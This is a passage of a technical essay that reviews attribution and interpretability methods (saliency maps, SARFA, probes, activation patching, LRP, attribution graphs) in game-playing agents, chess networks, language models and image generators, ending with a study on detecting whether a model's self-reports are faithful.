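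The maps had therefore identified the agents that would fail, and maps from three other methods showed the same excess relevance on the bricks. The result also shows that it is risky to apply a conclusion about Breakout from a DQN to an actor-critic agent. But it concerns only the agents' reliance on the bricks' appearance and does not explain why they relied on it.

Beylier and colleagues came closer to testing for a goal by using a version of Pong with two balls. They gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball, and the agents usually went for the one with more relevance. Swapping the colours didn't change this. For agents rewarded for hitting both balls, the reward scheme might have been enough to predict their preferences. The agents that got nothing for hitting the second ball are more informative, because that ball still had some relevance in their maps and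 they still sometimes went after it.

Even a map that highlights all the right objects can suggest the wrong strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. But these agents were estimating the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball's height in ordinary Pong, and they played worse when that paddle was hidden or moved differently. One such change holds the opponent still after it returns the ball, which should make the game no harder for a person. Greydanus and colleagues had inferred from their own maps that a Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent, and a test of this kind could have confirmed it.

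A test of single frames can also miss effects that take time to appear, since an agent may recover from one bad move or fail much later because of it. For robots that act on camera images and instructions, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) replaces an input during chosen phases of a task, lets the robot continue to the end of the run, and scores the input by its effect on success. Each run starts from the same state, but the robot gets new observations as its actions change the scene. This score is a more direct measure of behaviour than the change in one set of logits when a spot is blurred. It still doesn't identify the goal, because a robot can need the same camera image for many purposes.

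## From a highlighted piece to a claim about understanding

Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen, and a saliency map of the move marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. An observer may conclude that the program understood the attack. This conclusion combines four claims, and each can be false even if the ones above it in this table are true:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
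| The output depends on the rook | The output changes when someone removes or moves the rook | A faulty method can mark a rook that has no effect |
| The network represents the rook on its square | A probe can read the rook's position from the activations, and does worse on suitable controls | A program that adds 5 points for every rook depends on the rook but keeps no record of where it stands |
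| The network uses that representation to choose moves for a purpose, such as giving mate | Changing the representation changes the move as the purpose predicts | A network can register a mate and play something else |
| The network understands the position | It handles the same idea in positions unlike those it trained on | A network can find a mate in familiar patterns and miss it in unfamiliar ones |

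A saliency map can support only the first claim. Chess is a good test case for the others because players have named many concepts and programs can calculate whether a position contains them.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a method designed to show which pieces matter for a particular move. SARFA removes one piece at a time and compares the Q-values, the program's estimates of how good each move is.

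In the main example from Puri and colleagues, the chess engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. A knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen makes all of White's moves worse by about the same amount, so the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues highlight the queen, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move better but doesn't affect the move to b6. Puri and colleagues want both the queen and the pawn to get low scores, so they require a change to be specific (it affects the chosen move more than the others) and relevant (effects on the other moves don't count).

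For specificity, SARFA turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how far the chosen move's share falls:

Δp = P(chosen move) before the removal − P(chosen move) after it

For relevance, it calculates the shares again without the chosen move. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares after and before the removal, which is zero if they stay the same and grows as they change. The score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and a term K, which is low if either of them is low:

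K = 1 / (1 + D), S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Take three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, of which the program chooses the first:

| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Δp | K | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every move loses 5 | −3, −4, −5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| The second move gains 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| The second move gains 6 | 2, 7, 0 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

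SARFA handles the first case correctly, whereas Iyer and colleagues' method would give that piece a score of 5. But the last two rows describe pieces like the pawn on c6, and one of them outscores the piece the chosen move depends on. Making the second move better changes the shares among the alternatives only moderately, because it was already the best alternative. If there are only two legal moves, the one alternative always has a share of 1, so K can't lower the score.

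### Agreement with chess players

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and took the majority view. The area under the curve for SARFA was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen marked piece outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time. The area stayed at 0.92 after they removed a random unimportant piece from every puzzle.

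They also gave fifteen puzzles to forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The text of the paper describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these numbers.

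SARFA maps are evidently good hints. But Huber and colleagues object that agreement with experts measures whether a map matches human reasoning (its plausibility), not whether it matches the agent's reasoning. If a program found the right move for a reason experts wouldn't consider, a faithful map would score badly on this dataset.

The engine, Stockfish 10, scores each position with a heuristic and searches through possible continuations, unlike a neural network that picks a move without searching. Removing a piece changes all the positions that the search reaches, so the map reflects the evaluation and the search together. We know that Stockfish looks ahead because its programmers built it that way, and nobody could have learned this from the map.

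### What a map of the pieces leaves out

In another of Puri and colleagues' examples, White's queen captures on h7. The black king has to take it, and a rook then gives mate on h5 while a bishop guards the escape square g6. The SARFA map marks the queen, the rook and the bishop, but it doesn't show the order of the moves, that Black's reply is forced, or that the bishop guards g6. The researchers supply these facts from their knowledge of chess. A program that had memorized the rule of capturing on h7 when these three pieces stand on these squares could produce the same map without looking even one move ahead.

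Two different plans can also depend on the same pieces. For example, suppose Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on h1, a rook on b1 and a queen on b3, with White to move. White can give mate by moving the queen to a3 while the rook guards the b-file, or by moving the rook to a1 while the queen guards the b-file. Each mate needs both pieces, so a map based on removing pieces marks the queen and the rook both times, although they have swapped roles.

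Relations between pieces are missing for a similar reason. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, gives every piece except the kings a SHAP score for its contribution to Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. In one position, a black queen gets an unusually poor score and a white bishop a high one, and Spinnato suggests that this can help a novice notice that the bishop pins the queen. But a trapped queen could score just as poorly. The pin is a relation between the bishop, the queen and the king behind the queen, and a list with one number per piece cannot represent it. Spinnato also warns against reading a piece's score as the effect of removing that piece from the actual position.

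A map doesn't show which alternatives the program rejected, either. Puri and colleagues made separate maps for the three best moves in a position. These show what each move depends on, but not whether the program compared the moves or why it preferred one. Because SARFA only removes pieces, it can't mark an empty square, even when an open line is the reason for the move. Goals are even harder to identify from a map, because a program playing for a quick win and one playing only to avoid losing may depend on the same pieces.

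### Concepts inside AlphaZero

To find out what a network represents, researchers have to examine its activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and calculated the value of many human concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens mate, for each position. Then they trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations in each of the network's 20 blocks, at many stages of training. They restricted each probe to a small part of the activations so that the probe couldn't compute the concept itself.

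One of the concepts was the overall score that an older version of Stockfish gives a position. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75% of the variance in this score. Accuracy was very low early in training, so the probe does not work as well on an untrained network. As further controls, the researchers trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. Mate threats became easier to predict from block to block, which the researchers take as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

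In 12 positions, the probe erred by scoring the position far more favourably for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can use its search to resolve such exchanges, but AlphaZero's network has to account for more of them in advance.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have found something that only correlates with it. Changing the position doesn't always settle this, because changing one chess concept can change another. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly is a better test of use, but it can put the network in a state that no real position produces.

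*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested separately whether AlphaZero represented human concepts in the board game Hex and whether it used them. It reports that the agent represented and used many of these concepts but sometimes failed to recognize a winning move or had no preference for it. The agent was worse at concepts about useless cells, perhaps because a wasted move does no harm when it doesn't change the result. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, kept those that they could teach to another AI agent, and then worked with four grandmasters to see whether people could learn them. This is good evidence that the concepts are useful, though not that AlphaZero chose a given move because of one.

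### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on the network's activations. They studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search program. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

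In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, chosen so that the network's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
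3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fall.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, 61 squares were neither altered nor the destination of the first or third move. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

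The researchers also found an attention head, a component that carries information between squares, that often links the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

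This is much better evidence of look-ahead than a saliency map, because it connects information about a later move to the present choice. But the puzzles were selected to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the puzzles where it landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also don't describe the algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in the puzzle game Sokoban, likewise criticizes such work for covering particular mechanisms and not the whole algorithm.

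*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Both affected the first move in some types of puzzle, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. However, the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares of their own, which would be odd if the network planned by working through them. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

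### Solutions that the network finds and doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was still present in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the result favored the position after the correct move.

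They suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The explanation is plausible, but the 71.7% makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4% of the solutions that the network had found and dropped, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to override. Sacrifices often work in puzzles, so giving less weight to threats helps with both kinds.

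Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a similar failure in a newer Leela network. The network gave a mate in one a probability of only 28.8%. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A removal map would correctly give this pawn a large negative score, but it would not show why the pawn affects the network's output.

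Lin and colleagues broke the activations down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Suppressing the feature that detects the pawn raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%. They traced the effect partly to a feature for queen exchanges, which seems to reflect whether White's queen is protected. But changing that feature directly raised the probability by only 3.62 percentage points, so most of the pawn's effect remains unexplained. Across many positions, the features that mattered most for the two leading moves overlapped by only about 7%, which suggests that the network evaluates rival moves largely in parallel.

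Features of this kind can also capture relations that a map of pieces leaves out. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features that respond to forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. The researchers interpreted these features by looking at the positions that activate them most, so it would still take interventions to show that the network uses them.

### Unfamiliar starting positions

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim of understanding with Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled. The network studied was a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. Probes trained on ordinary positions recognized knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, with 83.6% accuracy in ordinary chess and 72.4% in Chess960. Lomasov and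 colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than conceptual understanding.

The drop could also come from the probes, which may have learned cues that hold only in ordinary positions. Training probes on Chess960 alone didn't solve this, because the researchers had only 40 such positions for each concept. They also found concepts harder to read from the deeper layers, which they interpret as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero, and suggest that the network may have finished using the information or stored it in a form that linear probes can't read.

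The network's results in play are stronger evidence against understanding than the probes are. Its rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess, but Lomasov and colleagues report that it plays Chess960 closer to amateur level, although the pieces move the same way and the strategic principles are the same. Weaker play doesn't show which concepts failed to transfer. To find out, researchers would have to change the network's representation of an outpost in both ordinary and Chess960 positions and check whether its choice of move changes in the same way.

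## Attribution in language models and other transformers

Leela's network is a transformer, and so are nearly all current language models. Most attribution methods described so far were designed for networks that multiply activations by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies activations by other activations, and divides them by quantities that depend on the input. A language model generates one token at a time, so each token of an answer is a separate prediction with its own attribution scores.

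### Attention weights as explanations

An attention head lets one token collect information from others. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. The match zᵢ between the collecting token's query and the key of token i determines how much of the value vᵢ the head takes:

A = softmax(z), output = Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ

The attention weights A resemble attribution scores because they are positive and add up to 1, but Jain and Wallace disputed reading them that way in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing words, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that weights chosen after training for a single prediction reveal little about a network that learned to produce its own, and that whether attention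 counts as an explanation depends on what someone wants from one.

The formula supports the sceptics on one point, since a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 50 contributes 5. The weights also stay the same whichever output one wants to explain (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024, *AttnLRP*). Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers, solves neither problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout's scores with the effect of removing each word from short film reviews and found an average correlation of 0.08. Attention weights can still show which words a translation model lines up with each other, but they are not a substitute for attribution scores.

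### LRP through normalization and attention

Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's activations. One common version, RMSNorm, divides them by their root mean square:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(mean of all xⱼ²)

Doubling every input leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient times input scores for any output must add up to zero. For the inputs 3 and 4, the first output is 0.85, but the scores are 0.54 and −0.54. Ali and colleagues solved this in 2022 by treating the divisor as a constant. Each output then depends on only one input, and relevance passes through unchanged:

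Rᵢ before normalization = Rᵢ after normalization

In the example, the first input gets the whole 0.85. The drawback is that the second input gets nothing, although it affects the divisor.

Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants too, so all the relevance goes to the values. You and colleagues call this version CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues object that it ignores how the network chose the weights. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the output is O = Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ and has relevance R, then

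R(Aᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = Aᵢvᵢ / (2O) · R

The weights pass their half back through the softmax to the matches:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · [R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ)]

Half of each match's relevance then goes to the query and half to the key. The softmax rule doesn't conserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because a softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even when all the matches are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the matches. A hidden bias term absorbs that part.

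Suppose two tokens have match scores of 2 and 0 and values of 5 and 1. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52.

| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Match 1 | Match 2 | Absorbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CP-LRP | 4.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 2.20 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.84 |
| AttnLRP, both matches raised by 1 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 0.63 | −0.21 | 1.84 |

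Raising both matches by 1 has no effect on the attention weights or the output, but it changes the relevance of the matches.

You et al. found a similar problem in the product rule, whose scores depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, the rule gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if the network starts by multiplying the first two, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. They also trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits and computed the same function in both orders. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while the Integrated Gradients scores were identical.

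On BERT, they compared both versions of LRP with the effect of removing one word at a time, which they treated as the ground truth. The correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP on short film reviews, and 0.26 and 0.25 on longer ones. But removing single words misses words that can replace each other, like "dull" and "boring" in the earlier example. Their own removal test shows this. They deleted words from the longer reviews in order of relevance, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. The gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP, 6.36 for AttnLRP and only 3.14 for the single-word ground truth. A low correlation with that ground truth is therefore weak evidence against AttnLRP.

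Other versions of LRP lost relevance by leaving out parts of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary layers between them. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that LRP methods also left out the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. If the words contribute 3 to a logit of 5 and their positions contribute 2, a method that scores only the words breaks conservation and hides the effect of word order. Their method also attributes relevance to the positions.

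LRP also needs new code for every new architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) replace rules for whole layers with rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that software keeps to compute gradients. This record often lacks numbers LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software doesn't store them. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation until it can recover the missing numbers from elsewhere in the record.

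The rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. On questions about a passage of text, Lee and Millan Arias report a top-1 attribution accuracy of 93.70% for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. Wide coverage doesn't make the rules right, though. For c = a + b, they suggest dividing relevance by absolute size:

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

One rule splits the relevance of a sum a + b between its terms in proportion to their absolute values. If a is 5 and b is −4, b gets 44% of the relevance, with the same sign as a's share, although b lowers the sum. Transformers add the output of every block to a running total, so this rule could discard signs at each block, much as the z-plus rule does in convolutional networks.

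### Tests on generated text

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may use part of a picture early on and afterwards rely on its own description of it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed a method called VTRACE for this case. It calculates a direct influence W from each token to each later one, then adds up the influence along every path:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

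The constant γ sets how much weight longer paths get. Suppose an image patch has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.8 on a reasoning word, which has an influence of 0.9 on the answer. With γ = 1, the patch's total influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.82. In one of the paper's examples, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap's highest-ranked patch was 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

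They tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, by deleting or restoring tokens in order of score and measuring the likelihood of the model's original response. These are the results on MMStar, one of their six benchmarks:

| Method | Image tokens: insertion | Image tokens: deletion | All tokens: insertion | All tokens: deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
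| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| ReAGent | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |

FlashTrace follows a limited number of reasoning steps, and ReAGent replaces tokens and measures the effect. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. VTRACE was best on all six benchmarks and needed 31 GB of memory for about 3,000 tokens, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

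VTRACE balances the image scores against the text scores by masking each kind of input and measuring the drop in the response's likelihood. The test also measures this drop, which could look like an unfair advantage, but the balancing step explains little of VTRACE's lead. Removing it lowered average insertion for all tokens only from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470. A more serious limitation is that W keeps only positive influences, so the scores can't show that a token made the response less likely.

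In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) judged attribution maps by whether they help another model translate. They computed maps for a trained translation model, the teacher, and fed them into the attention of an untrained student. They reasoned that a map that captures how the teacher links source words to translated words should help the student. They measured the gain in BLEU, which counts the runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation.

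Maps from the teacher Marian-MT raised scores by up to 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic, all translated into English. Attention weights, Value Zeroing and gradient times activation at the encoder's last layer helped most. Value Zeroing sets one token's value to zero and measures how far the other tokens' representations move. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT helped less. Value Zeroing maps from a larger teacher, mBART, raised the French score by 35.9 points to 63.0, but mBART's attention maps made the German translations worse in three of four settings.

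Gains this large are possible because the maps contain information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the finished translation and gave them to the student during testing too. They acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare methods, but the comparison still favours maps that fit easily into an attention layer. When they trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, the ones it reproduced best also helped the student most. The choice of layer matters too. Gradient times input helped much less than gradient times activation, although it is the same calculation applied at the first layer instead of the last. The results therefore don't settle the dispute over attention weights in favour of those weights.

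### Estimating what a patch would do

The same mathematics can score a network's internal parts. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, needs a separate run for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the original activation and a′ is the replacement. Researchers can measure the error by performing the actual patch. This is a big advantage over input attribution, where they often disagree about what the scores should predict.

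The estimate fails where the function is flat. In the earlier example of 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of patching x to 0 is also zero, but the real patch lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect can be far too small when an attention head focuses on one token. Suppose a head divides its attention between a token with a value of 1 and a token with a value of 0, and the first token's attention score is higher by 10. The head's output is 0.99995, and its slope with respect to the score difference is about 0.000045. A patch that reduces the difference to 0 lowers the output by about 0.5, but multiplying the slope by the change of 10 gives an estimated fall of 0.00045, about a thousandth of the actual fall.

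AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects this by recalculating the softmax exactly when a query or key changes and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it gives the correct answer of −0.5. It also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If an activation raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, the true effect is 0.1, and a 10% error in either estimate is about as large. AtP* repeats the gradient calculation, blocking a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results, which makes it less likely to miss such an activation.

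Relevance patching, introduced in 2025, keeps the difference a′ − a but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP's rules. For a function of one number, such as tanh, the coefficient is the output divided by the input. At an input of 5, tanh is 0.9999 and its slope is 0.0002, while the LRP coefficient is 0.2. If a patch changes the input to 0, relevance patching correctly predicts that the output falls by 1, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.001. But if the patch changes the input to 2.5, relevance patching predicts a fall of 0.5, when the output falls by only 0.013. Relevance patching is therefore still an approximation, and its users need to check a sample of its estimates against real patches.

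Integrated Gradients can also correct the estimate by averaging the slope between a and a′. When only one activation changes, completeness makes the result exact. When many change together, the scores divide their joint effect among them, so an activation's score can differ from the effect of patching it alone.

### Graphs of a substitute network

Attribution graphs go further and score the influence of internal features on each other. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built them for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. They first trained transcoders, which imitate the network's ordinary layers using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Then they made a substitute network for one prompt and one step:

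1. Replace each of these layers in the part they studied with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error on this input.
2. Keep every attention weight at its value for this input.
3. Keep the divisors in the normalization layers at their values too.

On this input, the substitute gives the same output as the original. If the set of active features is also fixed, the substitute is linear, so the input to any feature is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and input embeddings, plus a constant. This sum is exact only for the substitute, and the graph can't show why the model attends to one token instead of another. For features in the image part of the network, earlier features accounted for an average of only 46% of the sum to be explained, and errors for 30%. For features in the text part, earlier features accounted for 84%.

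Mazur and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original network by removing features from that network. Removing them from the substitute couldn't test this, because the graphs came from the substitute. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time and measured the effect on the other 29. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for image features and 0.55 for text features. They cite a correlation of 0.72 from a similar test on a language model.

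These correlations show that the graphs contain information about the original network, but individual links are unreliable. Pairs of features with similar predicted effects could differ tenfold in their actual effects. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts if one feature promotes or suppresses another.

A practical test compared graphs with a simpler way of choosing features. When asked for a white stop sign, the model usually draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the feature for red together with three others, and a person who didn't know which method had chosen them judged the pictures:

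| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red, and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. Its main advantage was that it damaged fewer objects.

### Comparing a model's choices with its self-reports

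Attribution scores may also help when a model describes its own reasoning. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which hotel to book. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and room size. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They call a self-report faithful if it matches the weights inferred from the model's choices.

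Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its self-reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. These figures later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model on self-reports. They then taught new characters to copies of the early and late models by adding small sets of parameters, called adapters. This produced 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one gave faithful self-reports.

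Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients scored every part of each model's adapter twice, once for making choices and once for reporting on them. If the same parts produce both, the two lists of scores should be similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

To check the scores, they ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more of the effect in the faithful models, which suggests that the two tasks share weights throughout the adapter.

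The similarity score is better at distinguishing the two groups than at classifying individual models. Its standard deviation was 0.10 among the unfaithful models and 0.26 among the faithful ones. If both groups were roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.28 would misclassify about 2% of the unfaithful models and about 40% of the faithful ones.

Every faithful model started from the late version of Qwen3-32B and every unfaithful one from the early version, so the similarity could also reflect some other change between those two points in training. A stronger test would compare faithful and unfaithful models that started from the same version.
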